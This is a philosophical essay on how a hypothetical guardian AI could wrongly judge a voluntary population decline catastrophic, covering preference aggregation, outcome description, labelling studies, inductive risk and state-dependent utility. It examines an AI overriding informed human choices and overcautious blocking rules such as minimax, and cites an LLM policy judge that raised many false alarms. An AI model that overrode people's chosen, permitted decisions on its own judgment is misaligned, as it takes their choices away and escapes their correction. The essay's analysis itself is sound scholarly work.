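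Marklund and colleagues illustrate the definition with a grid of 48 by 48 squares. The best square has a reward of about 1 and the worst has a reward of about −1. The reward fades with distance from these squares and is close to zero in most of the grid. Past human effort has brought the world fairly near the best square, and without an agent it has an 80 per cent chance of moving one step closer at each turn. With a discount factor of 0.9, the baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the good starting position and 3.7 from expected progress. A trajectory that doesn't depend on where the two squares are is as likely to be near one as the other, so the orthogonal value is 0. At η = 0.5, the threshold for catastrophe is 3.9.

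The choice of η can change whether an agent's performance counts as catastrophic. Suppose an agent freezes the world in its starting position and scores 4.1. That is just above the threshold for catastrophe at η = 0.5. At η = 0.45 the threshold rises to about 4.3, so the same performance is catastrophic, even though nothing has become worse than it was at the start. The designer's preferences over trajectories do not determine which η is right for the word "catastrophe".

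They also don't determine whether the word fits at all. Marklund and colleagues doubt that a human designer would regard any path through the grid as a catastrophe. To show that the drop from baseline to orthogonal value can be catastrophic, they turn to the computer game Minecraft, where players build cities out of blocks. A random arrangement of blocks would almost certainly contain no parks or buildings, so the designer would lose everything that people had built. It would still be much better than the worst case, which for one imagined designer is a city of buildings shaped like giant spiders. They argue that a designer in such a complex environment *ought* to consider the drop catastrophic. This claim is still factual if "ought" is a prediction about designers, but if it means that a designer who didn't mind the loss would be making a mistake, the claim is an evaluation that the formula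 does not contain.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, March 2026) used different reference points. The upper one, contemporary value, was the best an agent could achieve by following a plan chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's preferences. A robot with an untrained neural network, for example, would probably fall over. The lower one, primordial value, was the best that could result from a highly capable agent pursuing a goal unrelated to those preferences, which might mean rearranging the whole world. Performance was catastrophic if it fell below a threshold, which could be anywhere from the primordial value plus half a standard deviation up to the contemporary value. If these limits were 0.1 and 0.6, whether a score of 0.5 was catastrophic would depend on the threshold chosen.

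The later definition makes that choice explicit by attaching a degree to the word. It also corrects what Marklund and colleagues came to see as a fault in the earlier definition, whose lower reference point depended on what an agent with an unrelated goal would actually do. If such an agent happened to do little damage in a given environment, the two reference points would be close together, and a small harm could count as a catastrophe.

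### Mistakes about values as mistakes of fact

Suppose the guardian AI blocks the custom of having smaller generations because it believes the decline would be catastrophic by the preferences of everyone now alive, when in fact almost all of them welcome it. On the preference-relative reading, the AI has made a factual mistake about what those people value, much as if it had got the birth rate wrong. An AI that knew what people preferred but didn't care, like Nero in Hume's example, would judge the outcome correctly and go wrong only in what it did next.

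If we apply the definition directly to the guardian AI, only the override could be catastrophic. The decline is the baseline, because the baseline is what happens without the agent, and without the guardian AI people adopt the custom and the population falls to 80 million. To ask whether the decline itself is a catastrophe, we have to compare it with a world where nobody adopts the custom. The people who knowingly chose the custom presumably prefer the decline to that world, and if so, it is not catastrophic by their preferences at any η.

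There may not always be a fact about what people prefer. Marklund and colleagues distinguish empirical uncertainty, which comes from not knowing how the world works, from specification uncertainty, which comes from not having had time to write down precisely what one knows or wants. They treat a designer's uncertainty about the reward function as entirely specification uncertainty, because they assume designers could specify their own preferences given enough time. An outsider who guessed wrongly about a finished specification would be making a factual mistake. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, often as they choose. Someone who has never thought about a world of 80 million people may have no definite preference about it for the AI to get right or wrong.

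Some preferences may also remain incomplete even after long thought. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between life in a democratic country with a risk of severe poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom. A person might think that neither option is better but also that they are not equally good. Someone might also be unable to rank a world with more wilderness against one with more living languages. No reward function can represent such preferences exactly, so there may be no single baseline value from which to measure a catastrophe.

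### Whose preferences?

A claim about preferences is only definite once someone has said whose preferences they are, and researchers often don't. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 papers on making AI systems follow human values. They found that 91 per cent did not refer to any specific group of people whose values the systems should follow, 82 per cent used preferences in place of values, and 79 per cent neither defined nor described values. The sample may overstate how much the wider field relies on preferences, because they found the papers through citations of four influential works, most of them about training AI on human feedback.

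If everyone's preferences count, somebody has to combine them. The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that is the main technical argument for doing this by addition. Suppose that every person, and the AI, ranks uncertain prospects in the consistent way that expected utility theory requires, and that they all share the same beliefs. Suppose also that whenever everybody prefers one prospect to another, the AI does too. Then the AI's utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs:

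*U*(*x*) = *w*₁*U*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*U*₂(*x*) + … + *wₙUₙ*(*x*).

The theorem does not say what the weights are. Harsanyi defended equal weights by imagining a decision-maker who is equally likely to turn out to be any of the people affected. But even equal weights require a common unit. If 70 people each gain 1 from the custom and 30 each lose 4, the total is 70 − 120 = −50. If the losers' scales should have been half as large, the total is 70 − 60 = +10. Individual preferences alone do not settle which scale is right, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that comparisons between people need a further normative justification. So two AIs could agree on every person's preferences and disagree about whether the decline is catastrophic by the preferences of the group. (Most of the people it would affect are also not yet born, and the custom itself helps to determine who they will be.)

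The AI would also need to know whether to use people's actual preferences or the ones they would have if better informed. Actual preferences can rest on ignorance. For example, people may support the custom because they have never pictured a town where most residents are over 60. Whether they would still support it after spending a month in one is a factual question, though a hard one. Using informed preferences can therefore correct many mistakes without outsiders judging the group's values.

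However, *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that such corrections bring in value judgments from outside. Actual choices reflect addiction, social pressure and passing fashions as well as values. Economists have proposed "laundered" preferences, with the effects of bias removed, but someone still has to decide which influences to remove and what counts as full information. A month spent in the ageing town seems to count as information and a month of propaganda about it doesn't, but a month of stirring speeches is harder to classify.

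Preferences also adapt to circumstances. People born into a world of 80 million might like it because they have known nothing else, and people today might dislike the prospect because they are used to crowds. Neither group has to be misinformed. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, preferences that change through drift or adaptation do not necessarily become better informed or more rational. Giving everyone more facts would therefore not settle whose preferences an AI should use to judge the decline.

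### Can a group's preferences be mistaken?

Edelman and colleagues object that models based on preferences cannot distinguish moral progress from arbitrary change. When a society that accepted slavery comes to reject it, such a model records a change of preference, just as it would for a change of fashion. Defenders of the preference view can reply that slavery was always catastrophic by the preferences of the enslaved, and that the mistake was to ignore those preferences. This is a good reply, but it relies on the principle that everyone's preferences should count, which is not itself a report of anyone's preferences. The slave-owners could have accepted every fact about what the enslaved preferred and still rejected that principle.

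The example suggests that the preference-relative reading does not capture what people ordinarily mean by "catastrophe", because "It wasn't catastrophic by their preferences, but it was a catastrophe" seems coherent. Disagreements suggest the same thing. Suppose Ann calls the decline a catastrophe and Ben denies it. If each is only reporting their own preferences, they can both be right and have nothing to argue about. If both are talking about humanity's preferences, a good enough poll should settle the argument. But Ann might accept the poll and say that most of humanity is making a terrible mistake.

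Part of the trouble is that a preference only ranks one option above another and leaves out the reasons, which is why Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call it a thin concept. Those reasons matter when an AI has to extend people's judgments to new cases. Two people may both prefer the decline to continued growth, one because it leaves more room for wild animals and the other because it makes cities less crowded. They would probably react differently if the abandoned suburbs became farmland.

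As an alternative, Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which represent values along with their structure and the reasons behind them. One existing method, Moral Graph Elicitation, interviews people about what they pay attention to when they make a meaningful choice. On how a chatbot should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, the interviews are meant to draw out considerations such as whether the advice is kind or supportive, rather than the slogans or preferred outcomes people might name. Applied to the custom, the method might show that people on both sides care whether the old have company and whether small languages survive. Some thick models also treat one value as an improvement on another if it corrects an error or omission in the other. With such a model, an AI could argue that a group was mistaken by standards the group would recognise, which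 a bare ranking does not allow.

Thick models lose some of the apparent neutrality of preferences, because their designers have to decide what counts as a value rather than a craving or a slogan. Edelman and colleagues accept this, but say they constrain only the form of values, not their content. That distinction may be hard to maintain, since a rule that excludes wealth as merely a means to other things will seem to restrict content to someone who treasures wealth for its own sake. The approach is also still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

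### The case for relying on preferences

The preference view is strongest where these difficulties make little practical difference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single scale of reward can work well in narrow contexts, such as buying groceries or planning a journey, where people readily trade one value against another. The difficulties may also matter little for extreme disasters, because people largely agree about them. Marklund and colleagues point out that almost anyone would agree that losing everything people have built over history would be catastrophic. When nearly everyone ranks an outcome far below the alternative, under any reasonable amount of information, the choice of weights hardly matters, so a guardian AI that blocked only such outcomes would rarely need a theory of value.

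Defining "catastrophic" by people's own preferences also protects them from an AI that thinks it knows better, because it gives them a way to prove the AI wrong. If the AI may say that a whole population is mistaken about what matters, nothing the population wants can count decisively against an override. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want to keep some of this protection by treating preferences as evidence of values, and by having AI systems follow standards that the people affected have negotiated for each system's role. For a guardian AI, such a standard might forbid overriding informed, nearly unanimous choices, whatever the AI concludes about their value. This seems more promising than defining catastrophe by preferences, although people would still have to agree on the standard.

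### Does a report of preferences give a reason to act?

Even if "catastrophic" only describes someone's preferences, calling an outcome catastrophic can still be a warning, because purely descriptive sentences can serve as warnings. The blog post *Descriptive and Evaluative Meaning* (2005) gives the example "There is a bull in the field." It also cites Foot's observation that people often use "dangerous" to warn, though nobody concludes that warning is part of the word's meaning.

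People who are told that an outcome would be catastrophic by their own preferences have a reason to stop, but they may have none if the preferences are someone else's. A listener could believe that abolition would be catastrophic by the preferences of slave-owners and still support it. The guardian AI's report therefore justifies an override only with a further premise, such as that it should protect people from what they would most hate to happen. That premise gives the AI no reason to intervene when the people it is protecting have chosen the outcome and still want it.

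## At which steps can a guardian AI err in calling a choice catastrophic?

Suppose people have agreed on when the guardian AI may block a choice. The AI must multiply the probability of a bad outcome by the loss that outcome would cause, and it may block the choice only if the product exceeds the loss from overriding. The loss from overriding covers what people lose when an AI forbids something they have chosen, and in the case of the shrinking population it is 20. The units are arbitrary, since doubling every loss would not change any decision.

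Suppose also that nobody is certain how long people will keep the custom. The AI thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that they will keep it for 200 years and that the population will fall to 80 million. It classifies this outcome as "collapse" and assigns that category a loss of 100. The product is 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the AI blocks the custom.

To reach that decision, the AI had to forecast what would happen, describe the outcome, classify it, weigh it, and judge that the evidence was good enough for a verdict. The table lists several errors it could have made and the figures it should have used instead.

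| What the AI got wrong | Correct probability | Correct loss | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9 | 100 | 90 |
| The forecast | 0.1 | 100 | 10 |
| The valuation | 0.9 | 10 | 9 |
| The classification | 0.9 | 10 | 9 |
| The forecast and the valuation, each by less | 0.5 | 30 | 15 |

An AI that made the valuation error understood that the decline was voluntary but greatly overestimated how bad a voluntary decline is. An AI that made the classification error had the right loss for each category, 100 for a collapse and 10 for a voluntary decline, and filed this decline under the wrong one. (Calling any loss "correct" assumes some standard of value.)

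The last row shows that it can take two mistakes together to make an override wrong. If the AI had got only the forecast wrong, the correct product would have been 0.5 × 100 = 50, and if it had got only the loss wrong, 0.9 × 30 = 27. The override would have been justified in both cases.

### Forecasting the decline

The correct probability here is the one the available evidence supports. If births recover and the population never falls, 0.9 may still have been correct, because an event with a 90 per cent chance fails to happen one time in ten. The AI makes a forecast error if, for example, it extends the trend of two generations and ignores good evidence that such customs usually fade.

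Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a safeguard that resembles the guardian's rule, though it would block the actions of an AI system instead of human choices. Before the system acts, a second system estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and rejects the action if the probability is too high. In a simple version, the probability that action *a* in situation *s* causes harm is

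P(harm | *s*, *a*) = Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × P(harm | *s*′),

where the sum runs over every situation *s*′ that might come next. The first factor is a forecast. The second is the probability that *s*′ counts as harmful, so it is a classification.

Multiplying the probability that an event will happen by the probability that it would be harmful can hide which of them is uncertain. If an AI is sure the population will fall but gives only an even chance that the fall would be harmful, the result is 0.5. The result is the same if the AI is sure the fall would be harmful but gives it an even chance of happening. More demographic data would help in the second case but might not in the first.

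Bengio and colleagues see an advantage in treating the meaning of an instruction as uncertain, since this stops an AI from committing to one wrong interpretation. But their mathematics is about estimating probability. They assume that somebody has already specified what harm is, possibly in ordinary language, and they leave producing data about which outcomes are harmful to future work.

### Describing the outcome

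The AI must describe an outcome before classifying it, and every description leaves something out. "A population of 80 million", for example, omits that people chose the decline. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome proposed a rule for which differences a description should include, while discussing whether people's preferences are consistent.

Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, describes Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences are circular, so they violate transitivity, the requirement that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Maurice can answer that staying at home looks cowardly when he has turned down a mountaineering trip, but not when he has turned down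 Rome. If staying at home counts as a different outcome in each case, his preferences are not circular.

Some answers like this are convincing. The economist Amartya Sen imagined a guest who chooses a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple. When offered both apples, the guest politely takes the small one, because the host will eat whatever is left. Taking the big apple and leaving the host an orange is not the same outcome as taking the big apple and leaving the host a small one. But if any difference can make two outcomes distinct, people can explain away every circle of preferences, and transitivity no longer rules anything out. Filipović's *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* discusses the same danger in attempts to rescue requirements of rationality by describing outcomes more finely.

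Broome's principle of individuation prevents this. Under the principle, two outcomes are different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If looking cowardly is not a good enough reason to prefer one evening at home to another, the two evenings count as the same outcome, and Maurice's preferences are still circular.

We can apply the rule to the shrinking population by comparing it with a case in which a virus makes most people infertile but does them no other harm. The population again falls to 80 million over 200 years, and nobody dies early. The two cases count as two outcomes if people's choice of the decline can justify preferring it, and as one otherwise. Someone who cares only about the number of lives would list one outcome, "80 million people", while someone who values self-government would list two. So people's values affect which outcomes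 they list, even before they assign a loss to any of them.

Mistakes in a list of this kind are hard to spot because every entry can be true and still leave out something that matters. If the designers were thinking of infertility when they assigned "80 million people" a loss of 100, the voluntary decline automatically gets the same loss. A demographer who checked the entry would find nothing false in it, even though it omits whether people chose the decline.

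Broome also considered another remedy, the requirement of indifference. It allows any number of distinctions but says that people must be indifferent between two outcomes unless some difference makes it rational to prefer one. An AI that followed this rule would list the voluntary decline and the infertility separately, and might give each a loss of 100. A critic could then compare the two figures and ask why they were equal. This rule seems safer for a guardian AI than the principle of individuation, although the list could become very long.

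Without any restriction on which outcomes count as different, the AI could make every series of overrides look consistent. If it blocked the custom in Peru and allowed it in Portugal, it could say that a decline in Peru is a different outcome from a decline in Portugal. To reject that excuse, people have to make the modest value judgment that the name of the country doesn't matter in itself.

Followers of Hume object to both of Broome's rules. They hold that a preference can be irrational only in combination with the person's other preferences or with a false belief. Broome replies that they then have no way to limit redescription and must accept any pattern of preferences. James Dreier tried to find a compromise, in which Maurice may distinguish the two evenings at home if he really cares about the difference. To test this, Dreier would ask whether Maurice prefers mountaineering or staying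 at home *when the alternative was Rome*, a choice that nobody could ever offer him.

Mamou answers that two people can make the same circular choices for different reasons. Someone might stay home instead of visiting Rome only because she feels homesick there when she knows she could have stayed home. Her choices seem reasonable too, but Dreier's question wouldn't capture the distinction she cares about. Mamou concludes that decision theory assumes a description that includes everything relevant to the person choosing, and that we need a separate theory to determine which descriptions do.

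If what matters is what people care about, interviewers could find out whether people distinguish a chosen decline from an imposed one. The list of catastrophic outcomes would then depend on facts about people's concerns. Somebody would still have to decide that the population's concerns, rather than those of the AI or its designers, determine the list.

### Is a classification error factual or evaluative?

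An AI that assigned a loss directly to every fully described outcome would not need a category such as "collapse", so it could never misuse one. But people who want to limit a guardian's powers will probably do so in words, such as "block only catastrophes", and the AI will have to decide which cases those words cover. Categories also let the AI apply what it has learned from past famines, plagues and wars to new situations.

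Suppose the AI classifies the shrinking population as a "collapse" because the fall is as steep as in the worst plagues. The correct product is 9, as with the valuation error, but the fix is different. Engineers who mistook this for a valuation error might cut the loss for "collapse" from 100 to 10. The AI would then allow the custom, but it would also allow a real collapse with a 90 per cent chance of happening, because 0.9 × 10 is less than 20.

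Philosophers who disagree about whether a thick concept has separable parts will describe this error differently. On Hare's view, a neutral description determines what counts as a "collapse", perhaps a steep fall in population that people did not choose. An AI that calls a chosen decline a collapse has therefore made a factual mistake, even though it forecast the decline correctly. Even Hare's view, which fits the simple picture of two errors best, has to allow for factual mistakes that are not about the future.

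A separabilist who follows Elstein and Hurka would expect the definition of "collapse" to contain a value term such as "loss". The AI might have misfiled the decline because it counted people who are never born as having lost something. That would be an evaluative mistake, but not the valuation error in the table, because the AI was right about how bad collapses and voluntary declines are. An investigator would have to check the factual and evaluative parts of the definition separately to diagnose a misfiling.

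An inseparabilist who follows McDowell would say there are no such parts to check. The AI had every neutral fact and agreed with its critics about the badness of collapses, but it did not understand what makes a plague a collapse. McDowell might well call this an evaluative failure, since understanding the point of the concept takes evaluative insight. Even so, it is not a valuation error, because that requires a *correctly described* outcome. If "collapse" is part of the description, the AI did not describe the outcome correctly.

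Whether a misclassification is a factual or an evaluative error probably depends on the category. If a law defines a disaster as an incident with more than 50 deaths, an official who misclassifies one has usually just miscounted. With "collapse" or "catastrophe" in their ordinary senses, two sides can agree on every figure and still disagree about whether it matters that people chose the decline. That disagreement doesn't seem purely factual, but engineers who treated the AI's mistake as a bad valuation would look for the fault in the wrong part of the system.

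### Labelling facts and judging violations

Engineers often teach an AI system to classify by showing it examples that people have labelled. So that nobody has to make an openly evaluative judgment, they could have people label only plain features and then use a rule to classify each example from those labels. For "collapse", labellers might say whether an event involved a steep fall in population, abandoned towns or a dying language, and the engineers would count it as a collapse if it had any of the three.

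Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether this method gives the same results as asking people for the judgment itself. They invented four codes, covering dress, school meals, dogs in an apartment building, and comments on a discussion forum. Each code prohibited three features. For example, a dog broke the building's code if it was large, poorly groomed or aggressive-looking.

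For each code, the researchers collected 2,000 pictures or comments and had 20 people label each one in each of two conditions. In the descriptive condition, people said which of the three features they saw, without knowing there was a rule. The researchers counted the item as a violation if a person reported any feature. In the normative condition, people read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then picked the features that justified their answer. The study recruited 3,373 people in all.

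The two methods should have agreed, because each rule depended only on the three features. However, the factual labels implied more violations under all four codes. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. For school meals, the two methods gave significantly different results on 37.8 per cent of the pictures, and on 63 per cent of those that people found hard to agree on.

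People in the descriptive condition also reported 11 of the 12 individual features more often. Counting an item as a violation if it has any of three features would not explain this, though it could inflate the total, because each question is another chance to say "yes" by mistake. There was still a gap when the researchers gave another group some context, such as by asking them to consider whether the dogs would suit small indoor spaces.

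Balagopalan and colleagues then trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and compared their output with people's direct judgments. The models trained on factual labels were less accurate and flagged more violations where people saw none. Their average loss of accuracy was about the same as that from adding 20 to 40 per cent random noise to the training labels.

A similar gap could change the guardian AI's decision. Suppose 10 per cent of people who consider a borderline decline directly would call it a collapse, and the AI treats this as a 10 per cent chance that it is one. The average loss is then 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 10 = 19. Multiplying by the 0.9 chance that the decline happens gives 17.1, and the AI allows the custom. If factual labels raised the figure from 10 to 28 per cent, the average loss would be 35.2 and the product about 31.7, so the AI would block the custom.

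It is less clear that the direct judgments are right. They are right by definition if the aim is to reproduce what people decide, but people might be too lenient when they apply a rule. Balagopalan and colleagues say it is an open question whether to establish the facts first or to judge first and justify the judgment afterwards. They suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge violations because a false accusation, unlike a wrong factual answer, may hurt someone.

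If that explanation is correct, the study does not show that description and evaluation are inseparable. Both groups could mean the same thing by "aggressive" but require different amounts of evidence before applying it to a dog. Hare could easily accept this. The experiment would be evidence about how people decide they are sure enough, which is the last of the guardian's five steps.

The classifiers in that study were much less capable than today's language models, which can judge a violation directly from the wording of a rule. *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2025) reports five experiments with 13 such models. Some of the cases separated a rule's text from its purpose. In one example, a restaurant bans dogs to prevent noisy interruptions by unruly pets. A blind man who brings in a well-trained guide dog breaks the rule's text but not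 its purpose, while a customer who brings in a naughty monkey violates the purpose but not the text.

The models' judgments closely tracked those of human participants and responded to both the text and the purpose of a rule, even in new cases written after the models tested on them had finished training. This is encouraging for a guardian AI, because the case of the shrinking population is similar to that of the guide dog. The population's decline is a "collapse" if the word means a steep fall in numbers, but a rule against collapses may not be meant to prevent it. However, matching human judgments is much easier in the restaurant case, because everyone knows why restaurants ban dogs, while people disagree about what is bad about a smaller humanity.

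*PROBE* (2026) reports a worse result for a language model that judged whether AI agents had complied with four policies. The model reported violations in 77 per cent of 207 cases, whereas two human annotators found them in 20 per cent. It raised 121 false alarms and missed only 4 real violations. Balagopalan and colleagues found the same kind of harshness, but nothing shows that the two results have the same cause.

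Splitting a judgment into separate criteria may not help. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) reports that models did worse after researchers replaced an overall label with individual criteria. The models often gave the same answer to two criteria that called for different answers, such as whether a text had a harmful attitude and whether it would help someone do harm. A guardian AI with the same weakness might fail to distinguish whether a population fell steeply from whether people had chosen the fall.

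### Weighing the loss

Even if the AI foresees the decline, describes it fully and classifies it as voluntary, it can still assign it the wrong loss. It might assign a loss of 100, for example, based on a theory that counts every life that never begins as a loss. If that theory is false, or the people affected would not accept it, the AI has made an ordinary valuation error.

The AI could also be wrong to put the harm of forbidding people something they have knowingly chosen at 20. Suppose the loss really is 100 and its probability 0.9, so the expected loss is 90, but the harm of taking such a decision away from humanity is 95. Overriding the choice is then a mistake, even though the AI was right about everything to do with the population. Designers who examined only its judgments about catastrophes would not find the error.

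Bengio and colleagues represent harm as something that either happens or doesn't, so their formula doesn't measure how severe a harm is. A single limit on the probability of harm would treat extinction and a broken window alike. To be stricter about extinction, designers would need a narrower definition of harm or different limits for different harms. Either choice would require them to compare losses, even though the system itself would only calculate probabilities.

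### Deciding that the evidence is enough

If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100 and blocking the custom as a loss of 20, then under the rule the AI blocks the custom whenever the probability of catastrophe is above 0.2. At a probability of 0.3, it would block a choice that it judged would probably be harmless. Blocking the choice might be right, but it would be wrong to announce that "this choice will be catastrophic." That announcement needs more evidence than blocking does, and someone has to decide how much.

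The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that decisions of this sort always involve values. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. People want to be more confident that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

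If Rudner is right, the AI can make a sound forecast and judge correctly how bad a collapse would be, yet err about how much evidence it needs before announcing a catastrophe. It might have good evidence for a probability of 0.9 and make the announcement, when it should have required 0.99 because a false announcement would cause panic. The mistake would still be partly evaluative, because the right standard of evidence depends on how bad it is to be wrong.

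Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report probabilities and let other people decide what to do, rather than accept or reject hypotheses themselves. His example was the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. The hypothesis does not mention who will receive the vaccine, and the same probability might be high enough for inoculating pet monkeys but too low for inoculating children. A scientist therefore cannot make a single decision to accept the hypothesis that suits both uses.

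"The custom will lead to catastrophe" raises the same problem. If the probability is 0.9 and the loss would be 100, the expected loss of 90 justifies an override that causes a loss of 20, but not a measure that causes a loss of 95, such as imprisoning everyone who promotes the custom. Officials can work this out if the AI reports the probability, but if it only announces a catastrophe, they may treat the question as settled for both measures.

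Jeffrey's proposal suits the guardian AI quite well, because the AI's rule already works with probabilities and never requires it to accept that a catastrophe is coming. Jeffrey admitted that his proposal describes ordinary science less well. Electrodynamics textbooks, for instance, list Maxwell's equations as laws without giving their probabilities.

Rudner had anticipated the proposal. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.9 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.9, and must have decided that the evidence for that hypothesis was strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should no more accept hypotheses about probabilities than any others, but he counted the objection among the most serious difficulties for his view.

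Douglas sides with Rudner in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*. She argues that estimating the uncertainty only pushes the value judgment back one level, since someone must decide whether the estimate is reliable enough. She adds that, to her knowledge, Rudner's critics never addressed this, but she overlooks Jeffrey's reply. A defender of Jeffrey could also point out that acting on a probability is different from accepting a claim about it. A bookmaker can offer odds without first concluding that they are correct, and the guardian AI can multiply 0.9 by 100 in the same way.

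However, the bookmaker does not answer Douglas's other argument, that scientists make uncertain judgments long before they calculate a probability and cannot always trace how those judgments affect the result. In a study published in 1978, researchers gave three groups of rats different doses of dioxin for two years, gave a fourth group none, and examined slides of the animals' livers for tumours. Over the next 14 years, three other groups of researchers examined the same slides and disagreed about how many rats had liver cancer.

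Anyone who classifies a doubtful slide risks missing a tumour or recording one that isn't there. Too many missed tumours make dioxin look safer than it is and lead to weak regulation, while too many false ones lead to needlessly strict regulation. A later, industry-sponsored review of the slides helped Maine weaken its water standards. Douglas concludes that scientists have to consider which mistake would be worse even when they record what look like raw data. She still accepts Hume's point that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is". "This slide shows a tumour" is a descriptive claim, but deciding whether it is accurate enough to record takes a value judgment.

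The guardian AI would depend on human judgments about past cases. For example, historians may have had to decide whether a town with patchy records collapsed in a famine or gradually emptied as people moved away. If they tended to write "collapse" in doubtful cases, perhaps because they thought it worse to overlook a famine than to invent one, the AI's judgments would reflect that caution. Reporting its conclusion as a probability would not remove this effect, and the AI might have no record of which cases had been doubtful.

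Designers can also deliberately make the probability estimate cautious. Bengio and colleagues point out that averaging the forecasts of rival theories of the world would understate the danger if the true theory is in a pessimistic minority. They therefore use the forecast of the theory with the highest product of plausibility and predicted probability of harm. They prove that the true probability of harm will be no higher than this forecast, given enough data of a suitable kind and provided the true theory is among the candidates.

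Suppose the AI is 90 per cent confident in a theory that gives the decline a 5 per cent chance, and 10 per cent confident in one that gives it a 90 per cent chance. The weighted average probability is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.135. Multiplying this by a loss of 100 gives 13.5, so the AI should allow the custom. Under the cautious method, the AI compares 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 with 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, selects the second theory, and uses its probability of 0.9. The product is then 90, and the AI blocks the custom.

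Under a still more cautious rule, minimax, the AI ignores probabilities and chooses the option whose worst result is least bad. The largest possible loss is 20 from an override and 100 from allowing the custom, so the AI would block the custom however unlikely the decline was. Jeffrey thought minimax too pessimistic as a general policy, though he granted that extreme caution is sometimes wise.

An AI that uses the cautious method's figure of 0.9 has not necessarily made a forecasting error, because its best estimate may still be 0.135. Its designers have decided that failing to stop a catastrophe is worse than blocking a harmless choice. For Jeffrey's division of labour to work, the AI would have to report both numbers, since people who see only the 0.9 could easily mistake a decision about caution for a prediction.

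## Can observers tell a mistaken forecast from a mistaken valuation?

Suppose the guardian AI blocked the custom of having smaller generations, and everyone now agrees that it should not have. To repair it, engineers need to know whether its forecasts or its values were wrong. They can study its decisions, ask it for the probabilities and losses behind them, or examine its internal workings.

### What decisions reveal

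Suppose the custom really has a 0.3 probability of lasting, and the decline it would cause is a loss of 30. The expected loss is then 0.3 × 30 = 9. An override causes a loss of 20, so the AI should have allowed the custom. A pessimistic AI has the loss right but puts the probability at 0.9, so it calculates an expected loss of 0.9 × 30 = 27 and blocks the custom. A severe AI also gets 27 and blocks it, because it has the probability right but puts the loss at 90 (0.3 × 90 = 27).

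Observers could not tell these AIs apart by changing the loss an override causes, since both stop blocking once that loss exceeds 27. A bet might work better, such as one on a power cut that does harm of 10 and will happen only if the custom lasts. The pessimistic AI should give up as much as 0.9 × 10 = 9 to prevent it, and the severe AI only 0.3 × 10 = 3. But this test assumes that a power cut is equally bad whether or not the custom lasts. The severe AI might think that any setback does three times as much harm to a shrinking population. It would then count the power cut as a loss of 30 and also give up as much as 0.3 × 30 = 9.

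The same trick works for every choice an AI could face. Decision theorists call each way the world might turn out a state, and they measure how good an outcome is by its utility, so that a loss of 30 is a utility of −30. Utility is state-dependent if the same outcome is better in one state than in another. Let *p*(*s*) be the probability of state *s*, and let *u*(*x*, *s*) be the utility of outcome *x* in that state. Choose any positive number *k*(*s*) for each state, and let *K* be the sum of *k*(*s*) × *p*(*s*) over all the states. Then define new probabilities and utilities:

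*q*(*s*) = *k*(*s*) × *p*(*s*) / *K*

*w*(*x*, *s*) = *K* × *u*(*x*, *s*) / *k*(*s*)

The new probabilities add up to 1. When we multiply *q*(*s*) by *w*(*x*, *s*), *k*(*s*) and *K* cancel, which leaves the original *p*(*s*) × *u*(*x*, *s*). Every option therefore has the same expected utility as before, and an agent that maximises expected utility makes the same choices.

Turning the pessimistic AI into the severe one requires *k* = 1/3 if the custom lasts and *k* = 7 if it fades, so *K* = 1. The table lists the losses each AI assigns, with its probabilities in brackets.

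| Option | Pessimistic AI, custom lasts (0.9) | Pessimistic AI, custom fades (0.1) | Severe AI, custom lasts (0.3) | Severe AI, custom fades (0.7) | Expected loss for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow the custom | 30 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 27 |
| Block the custom | 20 | 20 | 60 | 2.86 | 20 |
| Leave the power cut to happen if the custom lasts | 10 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 9 |

The severe AI's figures for an override have a natural interpretation, though they may look contrived. Forbidding something that people would have kept up for 200 years is arguably much worse than forbidding something they would soon have dropped.

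Observers also couldn't tell the two AIs apart by showing them the same new evidence, provided the AIs agree on how strongly it supports each possibility. If the evidence proved that the custom would last, the pessimistic AI would compare 30 with 20 and the severe AI would compare 90 with 60, so both would still block it. If the evidence proved that the custom would fade, both would allow it.

According to *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli 2015), the economist Edi Karni has often pointed out this equivalence. It undermines a famous attempt in decision theory to infer beliefs from choices. In 1954 Leonard Savage listed conditions under which a person's choices seem to reveal a single set of probabilities. They do so only if each outcome has the same utility in every state, and the choices cannot establish that.

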